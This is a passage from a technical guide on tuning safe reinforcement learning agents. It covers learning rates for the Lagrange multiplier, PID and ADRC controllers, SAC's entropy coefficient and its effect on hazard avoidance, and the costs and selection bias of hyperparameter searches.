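Slow rates have a drawback too, since they make λ rise more slowly. Each update adds η times the excess to λ, so λ can rise from 0 to 1.75 only after the excesses add up to 1.75/η, which is 1,400 at a rate of 0.00125 and 3,500 at 0.0005. Starting λ closer to its final value reduces this total in proportion.

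The model only illustrates plain ascent. The values of a and b are invented, real costs don't change linearly with λ, and the threshold doesn't apply to Adam.

Experiments only partly agree with the model. Stooke and colleagues varied the learning rate of λ on a task where a four-legged robot must reach goals. As the rate rose, the swings in cost became faster, as the model predicts, but they also shrank and finally disappeared, while the return suffered. On a related task, they found that a fast rate made the weight on cost jump between extremes from one update to the next, which left the policy little chance to learn the task. The model doesn't capture this because in it λ can push cost down without limit, whereas the weight λ/(1 + λ) can never exceed 1.

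In their 2022 evaluation of off-policy methods, Zhang and colleagues also found that the multiplier's learning rate strongly affects performance. They varied it for a single λ on a car with a speed limit, and for a multiplier network in a driving simulator. λ oscillated, and higher rates could degrade performance dramatically, especially with the network. They recommend a rate far below the policy's, and used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. These values shouldn't be copied into SafePO, because Zhang and colleagues update λ using the cost critic's predictions, with a limit of 0.1, while SafePO uses the cost of whole episodes.

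So the two studies disagree about whether a high rate makes cost swing more, but both found that it can ruin performance.

### Reacting to the present as well as the past

Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots know this kind of oscillation well. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual update of λ is exactly that. They add two terms, which makes it a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

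λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_previous)).

Here I is the running sum of the excess, kept at or above zero, and K_I serves the same role as the old learning rate. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so it drops as soon as cost does. The derivative term raises λ whenever cost is rising, even if cost is still under the limit.

In the linear model, the proportional term raises the threshold for oscillation from a/(4b) to

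a (1 + bK_P)²/(4b).

Setting the gain K_P to 0.1 raises the learning rate above which swings occur from 0.00125 to 0.01125, so a rate of 0.01 no longer causes them. A gain of 1 is too high, because the model overcorrects so strongly that cost jumps across the limit at every update.

Stooke and colleagues tested K_P at 0.25 and 1 over a wide range of K_I, with four runs per setting. On the four-legged robot's goal task, most of the swings were indistinguishable from noise once K_I was above 0.0001. Return stayed fairly high until K_I reached 0.1, so the usable rates spanned a factor of a thousand. Total violation during training also fell on all four tasks, including the hazard arena, when K_I was below 0.1. On a button-pressing task, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. But Spoor and colleagues found that neither PID nor the gradient update was best across tasks and limits.

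The right learning rate also depends on the size of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, and so do its starting value and all three gains. A rate that works on one task may therefore fail on another with larger rewards. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On the hazard arena, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and with rescaling the three training curves were nearly identical.

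### Slowing the policy as λ grows

Chen and colleagues keep a PID controller for updating λ and adjust the policy's learning rate instead. They first held λ fixed on a task where a simulated car must drive fast under a cost limit of 10. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when λ was 1, but worse when λ was 5. A larger λ makes the penalised objective more sharply curved, so a step that was small enough at a lower λ can overshoot.

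Their method recomputes the policy's rate at every update, as either

H₁/(λ + H₂) or H₁/(λ + H₂)²,

where a person chooses H₁ and H₂ separately for each rule. In the experiments, the first rule used 0.001 and 3, which halves the rate from 0.00025 to 0.000125 as λ goes from 1 to 5.

SafePO's division by 1 + λ has the same effect on a plain gradient step as the first rule with H₂ = 1. But if the policy is trained with Adam, the optimiser cancels most of that division because it normalises the gradient's size. Changing the learning rate itself avoids this problem.

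Chen and colleagues compared both rules with four constant rates on four tasks, with five seeds each. Using the same H₁ and H₂ on every task, the rules beat every constant rate on two circling tasks and roughly matched the best one on two running tasks. On the car task, they then scaled H₁ and the constant rate from a fifth to four times their original values. Average return over the eight versions was 514 with the constant rate, and 529 and 531 with the two rules. Most of the rules' advantage came at low values, where the constant rate learned too slowly. The average costs were 9.0, 11.0 and 9.9 respectively, so the first rule gained some of its return by exceeding the cost limit.

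Other methods go further and learn λ's own rate during training, by a meta-gradient.

### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents the newest of these controllers. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything other than λ that changes the cost as one disturbance, then estimates and cancels it. In training, this disturbance includes policy updates toward higher reward, noise in the measured cost, and changes in which states the robot visits.

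The method changes the update of λ in two ways. First, the controller follows a target that starts at the present cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the arena robot starts at a steady cost of 60 and the tightening speed c_r is 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after ten updates, 39 after twenty and 26 after fifty. (Sootla and colleagues instead started with a strict cost allowance and loosened it.) Second, an observer compares the actual change in cost with the change that λ should have produced, and adds the difference to the control signal.

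The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations, but in its comparison of four base algorithms on two tasks, violations fell by about 4% to 50% relative to the ordinary multiplier. On a race-car goal task, PPO exceeded the limit for 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. ADRC made little difference with two off-policy algorithms on the same task.

The gradual target seems to matter more than the observer. In another test with PPO on the race-car task, the full method had a violation rate of 33%. Removing the target raised it to 65%, and removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%.

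A person still sets c_r and two feedback gains, k_ap and k_ad. The algorithm estimates the observer's gain during training from ratios of small changes in cost. Those ratios could become very large when cost barely changes, so noisy costs may be a problem. Changing k_ap from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Even the worst value led to fewer violations than PID, at 79%, but choosing it would lose most of the improvement over PID. An agent can also avoid violations by doing very little, so k_ap shouldn't be tuned on violations alone.

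None of the three methods reduces the number of settings:

| Method | Settings removed | Settings added by hand | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Rate of λ | K_P, K_I, K_D | +2, plus smoothing for noisy costs |
| Adaptive primal-dual, with PID | Rate of λ, rate of the policy | K_P, K_I, K_D, H₁, H₂ | +3 |
| ADRC | Rate of λ | c_r, k_ap, k_ad | +2 |

The argument for these methods is that their new settings tolerate larger errors than the old ones. The evidence is strongest for PID's proportional term, which widened the usable range of K_I on all four tasks tested. This term is also the easiest to add to existing code, so it is a sensible first thing to try against oscillation.

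### How often to learn from each step

Off-policy algorithms have another setting that controls the speed of learning, the update-to-data ratio, which is the number of gradient updates for each new step of experience. A higher ratio lets the algorithm learn more from each accident because it reuses each stored step more often. With batches of 256, the algorithm uses each step about 256 times on average at a ratio of 1, and more than 5,000 times at a ratio of 20.

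A high update-to-data ratio can make an agent too cautious. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* compares its own algorithm, COX-Q, with CAL, an earlier method that combines pessimistic cost estimates with a high update-to-data ratio. The paper lowered CAL's ratio to 1 to keep it from becoming over-conservative on tasks where costs are rare. This is probably because a higher ratio would train the cost critics repeatedly on the same few violations, and CAL's pessimism would magnify their errors. It seems best to start at 1 when costs are sparse, and to raise the ratio only while the critics' predictions still match the costs of new episodes.

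COX-Q adjusts a different kind of step, the distance between the actions it tries during training and those its current policy prefers. It shifts actions towards higher predicted reward when predicted cost is under the limit, and looks for a shift that raises reward without raising cost when it is over. It shortens any shift that would take predicted cost past the limit, and allows only smaller shifts when costs in recent episodes have been too high.

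On tasks with a speed limit, this kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the cost limit, especially later in training. It made little difference on navigation tasks like the hazard arena, where reward and cost seldom conflicted and the main problem was critics that underestimated cost. At a simulated road junction without traffic lights, COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events in training and 12 collisions in 2,000 test episodes, while CAL, at its reduced ratio, had 739 unsafe events and 23 collisions. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference in collisions could be due to chance.

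### Reading λ's rate from the curves

Plotting cost, return and the weight λ/(1 + λ) together, with one point per update, usually reveals a bad learning rate for λ. Smoothed curves can hide the jumps that a high rate produces.

| Curve | Rate too low | Rate too high |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Over the limit for a long time, then falls slowly | Falls quickly, then swings rapidly or stays close to the limit |
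| Weight on cost | Climbs steadily and may still be climbing when the run ends | Jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 within a few updates |
| Return | High at first, then falls as λ catches up | Low or erratic, even while cost is within the limit |

Wide, slow swings are harder to interpret. If λ peaks at about the time cost falls back below the limit, λ is reacting too late. Lowering the rate should help according to the linear model, but in experiments by Stooke and colleagues, raising it made the swings smaller. Adding a small proportional term is safer than guessing which way to change the rate. If that isn't possible, a few short runs at a third and at three times the current rate should show which direction helps.

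Other problems can look like a learning rate for λ that is too low. If the weight on cost is above 0.9 and cost still won't fall, raising λ's learning rate can hardly change the policy update. The policy's own learning rate may be too low, the cost critic may be wrong, or the limit may be unreachable. If cost stays well below the limit while λ slowly falls, λ has overshot, and Adam's running averages of past gradients may be keeping it high.

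With Adam, a simple calculation can rule out some rates before training starts. A run with 50 updates and a rate of 0.035 can raise λ by roughly 1.75. If earlier runs on the task needed a λ of 5, the rate has to be at least 0.1, or λ has to start much higher.

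## Setting the entropy coefficient

Accurate critics and a steady λ determine which actions the arena robot's policy ranks highest. The entropy coefficient, α, affects how often the robot takes other actions, and therefore how often it enters a hazard by chance.

### How α sets the accident rate

When a robot has a fixed list of actions, the entropy of its policy π in state s is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

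where the sum runs over the actions a. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. For an agent that maximises return plus α times entropy, as SAC does, the best policy is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a, counting future reward, future entropy bonuses and the penalty on future cost. The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b.

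Suppose the robot can either steer round a hazard or clip its edge, and steering round has a value 1 higher. The softmax then gives clipping a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/α)), which is 0.7% when α is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.5 and 27% when it is 1. If the robot faces this choice 100 times per episode, and each clip puts it in the hazard for one step and adds 1 to the cost, an α of 1 produces an average cost of 27 per episode. This exceeds the limit of 25 even though the critics rank the two actions correctly.

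The same α behaves quite differently if the rewards change scale. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by ten widens the gap from 1 to 10, and at an α of 1 the robot then clips the hazard about once in 22,000 choices. The penalty matters in the same way. To keep the unsafe choice below a probability δ, the gap has to be at least

α log((1 − δ)/δ).

For a δ of 1%, that is 0.92 when α is 0.2 and 4.6 when α is 1. So α, the reward scale and the penalty have to be set together, and an α copied from a paper with different rewards is close to meaningless.

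In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ partly compensates for a bad entropy coefficient α, so the effect may show up in the return rather than in the cost. Some PPO code divides the advantage by 1 + λ but not the entropy bonus. When λ is 4, an α of 0.01 in such code is equivalent to 0.05 in code that divides both.

One advantage of a larger α is that errors in the critics affect behaviour less. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the temperature, α, limits how far apart two policies can be when their critics disagree. Suppose one critic values the safe turn 0.2 above the unsafe turn, and another values it 0.2 below. At an α of 0.2, the first critic's policy takes the unsafe turn 27% of the time and the second's takes it 73% of the time. At an α of 1, the figures are 45% and 55%. But a larger α also weakens the robot's response to real differences in value.

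### SAC's automatic rule

A fixed α can stop fitting as training goes on, because the scale of the Q-values often changes as the policy improves, as *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out. SAC therefore usually adjusts α to hold the policy's average entropy H at a target H̄:

α ← α + η (H̄ − H).

The coefficient α rises if the policy becomes too predictable and falls if the policy becomes too random. Most code updates log α, which keeps α positive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when α is adjusted this way, it is a Lagrange multiplier on a minimum-entropy constraint, much as λ is on the cost limit.

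The two multipliers can work against each other. When λ rises, the gaps between action values near hazards widen and the policy becomes more predictable. Its entropy drops below the target, so α rises and restores some of the noise. If every policy that meets the entropy target exceeds the cost limit, α and λ will both keep rising.

The default target, according to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), is minus the number of action dimensions. For the arena robot, which has two controls, that is −2, or −1 per control. The entropy of a continuous action can be negative, because the definition replaces the sum with an integral over probability density. A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69, and a uniform choice over an interval shorter than 1 has an entropy below zero. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

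H = log σ + 1.42.

A target entropy of −1 gives a σ of about 0.09. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) chose their targets more intuitively, by deciding what share of the action range the policy should spread over. The table shows targets both as σ and as a share of the range, for a control that runs from −1 to 1.

| Target per control | Share of the range, if uniform | Standard deviation, if normal |
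|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| −0.92 | 20% | 0.10 |
| −1 (default) | 18% | 0.09 |
| −1.61 | 10% | 0.05 |
| −2 | 7% | 0.03 |

SAC draws each action from a normal distribution and then squashes it into the allowed range with tanh, so the final actions are not quite normally distributed. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes that their entropy therefore depends on the mean as well as the spread. Squashing compresses the ends of the range most, so a robot driving at nearly full speed needs more noise before squashing to reach the same entropy. Near the middle of the range, a standard deviation of 0.09 is a good approximation.

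This calculation does not account for hazards, so a robot in a minefield gets the same target as a robot on an empty floor if both have the same number of controls. The target applies only to the average over states, so the policy can still be precise in a narrow gap and more random on open floor. The softmax tends to make the policy more precise where the critics give very different values to neighbouring actions. But if the cost critic blurs the edge of a hazard, the policy will be noisy there, where it needs to be precise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target for safety-critical control, or a separate safety layer that corrects the actions.

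The default also fails for reasons unrelated to safety:

- **The action range is too small.** A control that runs from −0.005 to 0.005 has a maximum entropy of log 0.01, or −4.6, so it can never reach −1. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that α then grows to infinity. Rescaling every control to run from −1 to 1 prevents this.
- **The robot has many joints.** On a basketball task for a simulated humanoid with 61 joints, *FastDSAC* (2026) compared the default target of −61 with a target of 0. With the default, the noise shrank too quickly and some runs got stuck at a return of about 300. There were only three seeds.
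- **The task prefers another value.** *Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic* (2023) found that targets from −2 to 0 per control all worked on three walking and hopping tasks, though the hopper did better with more entropy and the other two with less. A target of 1 made training fail on all three.
- **The actions come from a list.** The target is then usually a fraction of the maximum entropy. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) describes games in which the policy's entropy never got down to a very low target, so α kept falling exponentially.

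### PPO, where the bonus is often zero

In PPO, α normally stays at the value the user chose. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* set it to zero when comparing PPO with SAC. The policy still explores, because its standard deviation starts fairly large and shrinks as training favours particular actions.

The policy's standard deviation can shrink too early. In one of that paper's tasks, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. PPO learned a policy that kept the agent in front of the wall, where it earned reward for approaching the goal. The standard deviation then shrank until the agent no longer tried the actions that would have taken it round the wall.

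Researchers have long known about this sensitivity to the entropy coefficient. In a set of small grid-world safety tests from 2017, the experimenters trained A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, and changed only the entropy settings between tasks. The coefficient started between 0.01 and 0.1, and on five tasks they gradually lowered it to 0 or 0.01. A2C's entropy still collapsed occasionally, and they dropped the worst quarter of all runs before reporting results.

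### How entropy can keep a robot away from hazards

Two papers from 2025 reach what look like opposite conclusions about entropy and safety. *Viability of Future Actions* argues that an entropy bonus can leave the finished policy with a safety margin. It calls an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure for ever afterwards. A policy that takes only viable actions can't have an entropy above

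log(number of viable actions).

In open space on a grid, an agent has four viable moves, so its policy's entropy can reach log 4, or 1.39. Beside a cliff it has only three, which caps the entropy at log 3, or 1.10. With an entropy coefficient of α, the maximum bonus is therefore 0.29α lower for each step along the edge. SAC sums these bonuses over future steps, so its policy starts to turn away well before the agent reaches the edge.

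In the paper's grid world, each move earns a reward of −1, and the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. When α is 4, a step along the edge loses up to 1.15 in entropy bonus, so avoiding it can be worth an extra move. As α rose, the most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer.

The researchers then trained SAC on two simulated machines at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 seeds each and a fixed penalty for failure. The first was a pendulum rewarded more the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. The second was a one-legged hopper that had to stay upright. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure when the researchers disturbed each policy's most likely action. Control values range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper.

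| α | Pendulum, disturbance up to 1.0 | Pendulum, up to 1.8 | Hopper, no disturbance | Hopper, up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 85% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum trained at higher temperatures stood closer to upright and withstood disturbances that nearly always toppled the version trained at 0.1, though it gave up some reward. The hopper also improved, but its results varied a great deal between seeds, and without any disturbance it failed more often at 1.0 than at 0.8. In some high-temperature runs, it learned to stand still safely instead of hopping.

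The benefit depends on the penalty for failure. In one version of the grid world, an agent that falls off the cliff stays at the bottom permanently, where it can still choose any of the four moves because none has any effect. It collects the full entropy bonus there, just as it would at the goal. Only the penalty discourages the fall, and the paper shows that a high enough temperature α outweighs any fixed penalty. The penalty therefore has to grow with α, as in the example of the robot clipping a hazard.

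Even then, the guarantee covers only the most likely action. A softmax gives every action some probability, so an agent that samples its actions will eventually take an unsafe one. The paper proves that the most likely action is always safe above some finite penalty, and that a large enough penalty makes the probability of an unsafe action as small as desired.

### How entropy can mislead the policy

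*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* begins with an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state, and in either state the agent picks again. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then pick a number within 0.1 of zero.

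With α at 1, SAC prefers the bad state. The value of a state, including its entropy bonus, is α times the logarithm of the integral of exp(reward/α) over the actions. For the good state this is almost exactly

log(0.2 × e¹) = −0.61,

since the acceptable numbers span an interval of length 0.2. For the bad state it is

log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31.

The entropy bonus for being free to pick any number outweighs the worse reward. In the experiment, SAC's average first choice settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO with no entropy bonus learned the correct half. The paper also proves that adding suitable states to any task can make the entropy-maximising policy arbitrarily bad without changing the optimal policy. The proof does not show how often this problem occurs.

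Its experiments suggest that this does occur on realistic machines. With five seeds per task, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a path, and making a four-legged robot walk. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well with simplified dynamics but failed when it had to control all four rotors. SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including the hopper and the wall.

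A second pair of critics was then trained without the entropy bonus. A modified SAC followed this second pair where the two pairs ranked actions very differently. The table compares the modified SAC's returns with those of ordinary SAC.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC, switching between critics | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

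Switching helped most on the quadrotor. On the vehicle, returns varied more between seeds than between the last two rows. Automatic tuning worsened results on the quadrotor and the hopper. It applies one α in every state, but the problem is confined to a few critical states. The switching rule is not a practical replacement because comparing critics over the whole action range becomes unrealistic when a robot has many controls, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

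### Whether the two findings conflict

Both results come from the same pull towards states where many actions are acceptable. If only a fraction f of the actions is acceptable in some state, a policy that sticks to them gives up about

α log(1/f)

of bonus at each step there. Beside the cliff, f is three quarters and the loss is 0.29α. In the good state of the number game, f is a tenth and the loss is 2.3α. What differs is whether the agent can afford to stay away. The cliff walker has a wide route to the same goal. A quadrotor has no such route, because staying in the air takes precise thrust at every moment. The hopper is in between, since it can stay safe by giving up on its task.

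The size of the penalty also matters. In the number game, the good state is worth 2 more than the bad one when the agent chooses carefully, so SAC prefers the good state when 2.3α is less than 2, or α is below about 0.87. Keeping α at 1 and raising the penalty in the bad state from 1 to 1.4 would also make SAC prefer the good state. Neither change would be hard for a designer who knew that this was the problem.

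Choosing the most likely action makes the cliff walker safe, but the disagreement remains because the most likely first choice in the number game is wrong. Neither paper counts accidents during training, so the pendulum may fall more often while learning to keep its safety margin.

Entropy is a reasonable source of safety margin when failure is heavily penalized and wide, safe alternatives exist, but not when the task requires precision. The arena has open floor, but it also has gaps between hazards that require precision. If α is too large, the robot will probably take long detours or never enter the gaps.

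### Whether the critics need the bonus

SAC uses the entropy bonus in two places. In the policy update, it keeps the current action from becoming too predictable. In the critics' targets, it gives the agent extra reward for reaching states where it will behave randomly. Yu and colleagues tested whether the second use helps by comparing ordinary SAC with a version that leaves entropy out of the critics and another that subtracts a running average from the bonus so that its mean is zero.

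The simplest test was a row of five positions. Each step gave a reward of −0.05 until the agent reached the far end, which ended the episode. With α at 0.2, a random policy received an entropy bonus of about 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 per step, a net gain of 0.09, so under ordinary SAC the agent had no incentive to reach the end. The same thing happened with a two-legged walker, which did the splits and lay on the ground collecting bonuses until time ran out.

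The opposite error seems more dangerous. With SAC's default target, entropy is negative, so the entropy bonus reduces the reward at every step. A robot with two controls, an entropy of −2 and an α of 0.2 loses 0.4 per step, or about 40 in total when the critic's discount is 0.99. If a mistake ends the episode, as it did for the cart and drone of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, it also stops these losses. A failure penalty below 40 might then be too small to discourage mistakes, unless the robot gets enough reward by continuing. The hazard arena avoids this problem because its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

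Yu and colleagues also ran the three versions with a multiplier on six customised Safety Gym tasks, which allowed the point robot at most one constraint violation in 2,000 steps. On the goal and button tasks, ordinary SAC learned more slowly but reached similar success rates. On the pushing tasks, it made little progress and was still over the limit after 5 million steps, while both modified versions met it. This is probably because changes in λ already alter what the critics have to predict, and a changing entropy bonus alters it further. These results are the most direct evidence for safe reinforcement learning, and they favour leaving the bonus out of the critics.

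Later work on agents that choose from a list of actions supports the same conclusion. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) linked the standard version's poor performance on video games to a collapse in its entropy. Lowering α's learning rate helped, but removing entropy from the critics solved the problem without extra tuning. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) describes a shooting task with 300 possible actions, where hitting a target left fewer good actions and therefore a smaller entropy bonus, so SAC in effect penalised progress. *Mind Your Entropy* instead constrains entropy over whole trajectories.

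Removing the bonus from the critics would also remove the safety margin in *Viability of Future Actions*, though, because that margin comes from adding up future entropy. PPO's bonus should not produce the margin either, since it never enters the critics. The policy can still learn some caution from noise, because a robot that steers erratically near a hazard has more accidents there, and the cost critic learns to predict them. Yu and colleagues found that when they added an unfamiliar obstacle after training, an agent without the bonus in its critics did slightly better than one with it, with a return of 9.68 against 9.46. That was one navigation task, and it didn't test disturbances near a failure boundary.

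### Lowering α over time

Automatic tuning already works as a schedule. According to Yu and colleagues, the official SAC code starts α at 1, with a suggested learning rate of 0.0003. With Adam, log α then changes by at most about 0.0003 per update, so α needs at least 7,700 updates to fall to 0.1. At one update per step, this takes about eight episodes in the arena. Starting α at 0.1 shortens the phase when the policy is most random, but it sometimes hurt performance in their experiments, including on a walking task with obstacles where the agent needed to explore widely.

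People who want entropy only for exploration usually lower α towards the end of training. Suppose that a multiplier λ holds the robot's cost at 25, of which 10 comes from random steering. As the noise fades, the cost drops towards 15, λ falls, and the robot begins to cut corners until the cost is 25 again, so it earns more return but is no safer. Training also has to continue for a while after the last change in α so that λ can settle.

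*Viability of Future Actions* advises against lowering the temperature α if the aim is robustness, because doing so makes the policy drift back towards the edge. To keep the margin, a practitioner should train at the chosen α to the end and remove the noise only at deployment. Another option is to use an algorithm that learns α from an objective that includes safety.

### Sampled or most likely actions

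Most SAC code can run the trained policy either by sampling each action, as in training, or by taking the centre of the action distribution. People often test with the second method, which removes deliberate randomness. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, for example, reports scores from 30 test runs per seed without random actions, but updates λ from the costs of training episodes, where actions are sampled. The cost limit therefore applies to a noisier policy than the one tested. Readers can't tell how much noisier, because the paper's table of settings omits both α and the target entropy.

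The policy without noise should usually have fewer accidents, but it isn't the policy the cost critic learned about, and it can behave worse. If a robot is equally likely to pass a hazard on the left or the right, its average steering command may point straight at the hazard. A robot without noise can also get stuck in a spot that a random turn would have got it out of, and if that spot is inside a hazard, the robot incurs cost at every step.

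### A procedure for choosing α

To choose the entropy coefficient α, a designer can first fix the reward scale and rescale every control to run from −1 to 1. The next step is to find the narrowest passage that the task requires, and estimate what fraction of commands is acceptable there and how many steps it takes. If a fifth of commands is acceptable for 20 steps, SAC with entropy in its critics loses an entropy bonus of about 20 × 1.61α, or 32α, by going through. If getting through is worth 5, α has to be below about 0.16. The estimate is crude, but it can rule out a bad value before training.

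For SAC with a multiplier, a sensible start is to leave entropy out of the critics, set the target entropy to −1 per control and tune α automatically. A reasonable initial α is 1 in a simulator, and 0.1 or lower where accidents matter. If sampling actions causes many more accidents than taking the most likely action, the next step is to lower the target towards −2 per control. If the robot has to withstand disturbances and has room to keep its distance from hazards, a better option is to put entropy back into the critics, fix α, and compare a few values, raising the penalty in proportion to α. For PPO, it makes sense to compare coefficients of 0 and 0.01 over several seeds, and to keep the bonus only if it raises return at the same constraint cost.

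The records below separate the common problems.

| Record during training | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy near hazards and on open floor | Similar in both places | The cost critic blurs the hazards, or α is too large |
| α and λ on one plot | Both keep climbing | The target entropy and the cost limit are incompatible |
| α × entropy beside the reward per step | Similar in size | The agent is working for the bonus |
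| Standard deviation of each control | Near zero before return has improved | Exploration stopped too early |
| Episode length, if failure ends the episode | Changes without progress on the task | The agent is prolonging a bonus or escaping a charge |
| Cost with sampled and with most likely actions | A large difference | Random actions cause much of the harm, or the centre of the distribution is unsafe |

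Before deployment, engineers should test both the sampled version of the policy and the version that always takes the most likely action, using the same starting states and disturbances as large as the real motors and sensors are likely to produce. If the most-likely-action version stays within the limit, they should deploy it. If only the sampled version does, they should find out why before using either, because a robot that needs random steering to stay safe has probably learned something wrong about the hazards.

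## Searching for good settings and reporting the search

The procedures so far adjust one setting at a time. This can miss the best combination, because the right value of one setting often depends on another. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found that a larger λ needed a smaller policy learning rate. If someone tunes the learning rate under a loose cost limit and then tightens the limit, λ rises and the learning rate may be too high.

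Trying every combination of settings soon requires a lot of computing time. Five settings with three candidate values each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and using five seeds for each takes 1,215 runs. At about 23 core-hours per run, the average in the study by Spoor and colleagues, the search would use roughly 28,000 core-hours for one task and one cost limit. Changing one setting at a time from a starting point takes only 11 combinations, or 55 runs, but never tests two changes together.

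### How much the settings interact

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied 11 settings of PPO, 7 of SAC and 8 of DQN, an algorithm for agents that choose from a list of actions. Their tasks included grid worlds, pendulums and simulated walking robots, and none had a cost limit. Nearly every setting mattered, and the worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 comparisons. One or two settings usually accounted for most of the variation on a task, but they differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on one pendulum task and the clip on another.

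Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions between settings on the two pendulum tasks where they looked for them. This strengthens the case for using random search, in which every run draws a new value for every setting, instead of a full grid. Forty random combinations cover 40 values of each setting, whereas the grid of 243 covers only three. That is a great advantage when one or two settings matter most and nobody knows which.

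A constraint probably adds interactions that these experiments could not show. The multiplier responds to every other choice that affects cost, and replacing it doesn't necessarily remove the interactions. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) avoid multipliers because multipliers can make training unstable. When no permitted update meets all the limits, their method moves the policy in a direction that reduces every violated cost at once. Their proof that this leads to a safe policy requires each update to be small enough. A slack setting makes the method aim slightly below each limit, and reducing the slack also reduces the update size the proof allows, so someone has to choose the two together.

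A search for good settings in safe reinforcement learning has to judge both reward and safety, because they can favour different values. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots with a version of PPO. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that a designer has marked as safe, and one term in the training loss makes the policy imitate the controller's successful recoveries. On a two-legged running robot, a weight of 0.01 on this term gave the highest reward but led to 142 falls per run. Daneshmand and colleagues chose a weight of 0.001 because it led to only 33.

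### Harm done while tuning

Every trial run on a real machine can do harm. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) gives the cost and risk of gathering data as one reason exhaustive searches are so expensive in reinforcement learning. A ten-million-step run exactly at the arena's limit includes 250,000 steps inside hazards, so 1,215 such runs would include about 304 million. A real search would probably include more, since part of its purpose is to find out which settings are bad.

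The total harm from developing an agent is therefore

harm in pretraining + harm in every trial run + harm in the final training run.

Most papers report only the last term. Daneshmand and colleagues also count the first. On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, their method averaged 830 falls per training run, compared with 17,458 for ordinary PPO, a 21-fold reduction. But training the recovery controller had already caused 5,469 falls. Counting all of those against a single run lowers the reduction to 2.8-fold. On Ant, another four-legged robot, the reduction shrinks from 43-fold to 2-fold. If 40 runs share one controller, the reductions are 18-fold for the Go1 and 29-fold for Ant. Spreading the harm this way is fair for a research group that trains many agents, but not for a company that trains one robot once.

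These totals still leave out the falls during tuning. On the Go1, Daneshmand and colleagues tuned two competing methods with 59 runs. Multiplying the average falls for each setting by its number of seeds gives a total of about 168,000 falls, as many as in 200 runs of SafeExplorer. These falls all happened in a simulator, but on hardware the search would have done far more damage than the training run it was meant to improve.

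The number of trials is a poor measure of the harm they cause, because one bad choice can do more harm than many good ones. CPO averaged 37,364 falls per run on the Go1, 45 times as many as SafeExplorer. A practitioner should do as much of the search as possible in a simulator. Any trials on the real machine should begin with a strict limit and stop when the total harm reaches a level fixed in advance.

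### Why the best run looks safer than it is

Suppose someone tries 20 combinations of settings on the arena, with one run each. All 20 have a true average cost of 28, so none meets the limit of 25. The measured cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4, which is between the spreads Spoor and colleagues found on the arena and the circling task. Each run then has a 23% chance of showing a cost below 25 by luck, so at least one of the 20 will almost certainly appear to meet the limit.

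The researcher picks the run with the highest return among those that appear to meet the limit. Its measured cost will be about 22.7 on average, but the true average cost of its settings is 28. The paper therefore reports the method as safe, although repeating the training with new seeds gives unsafe results.

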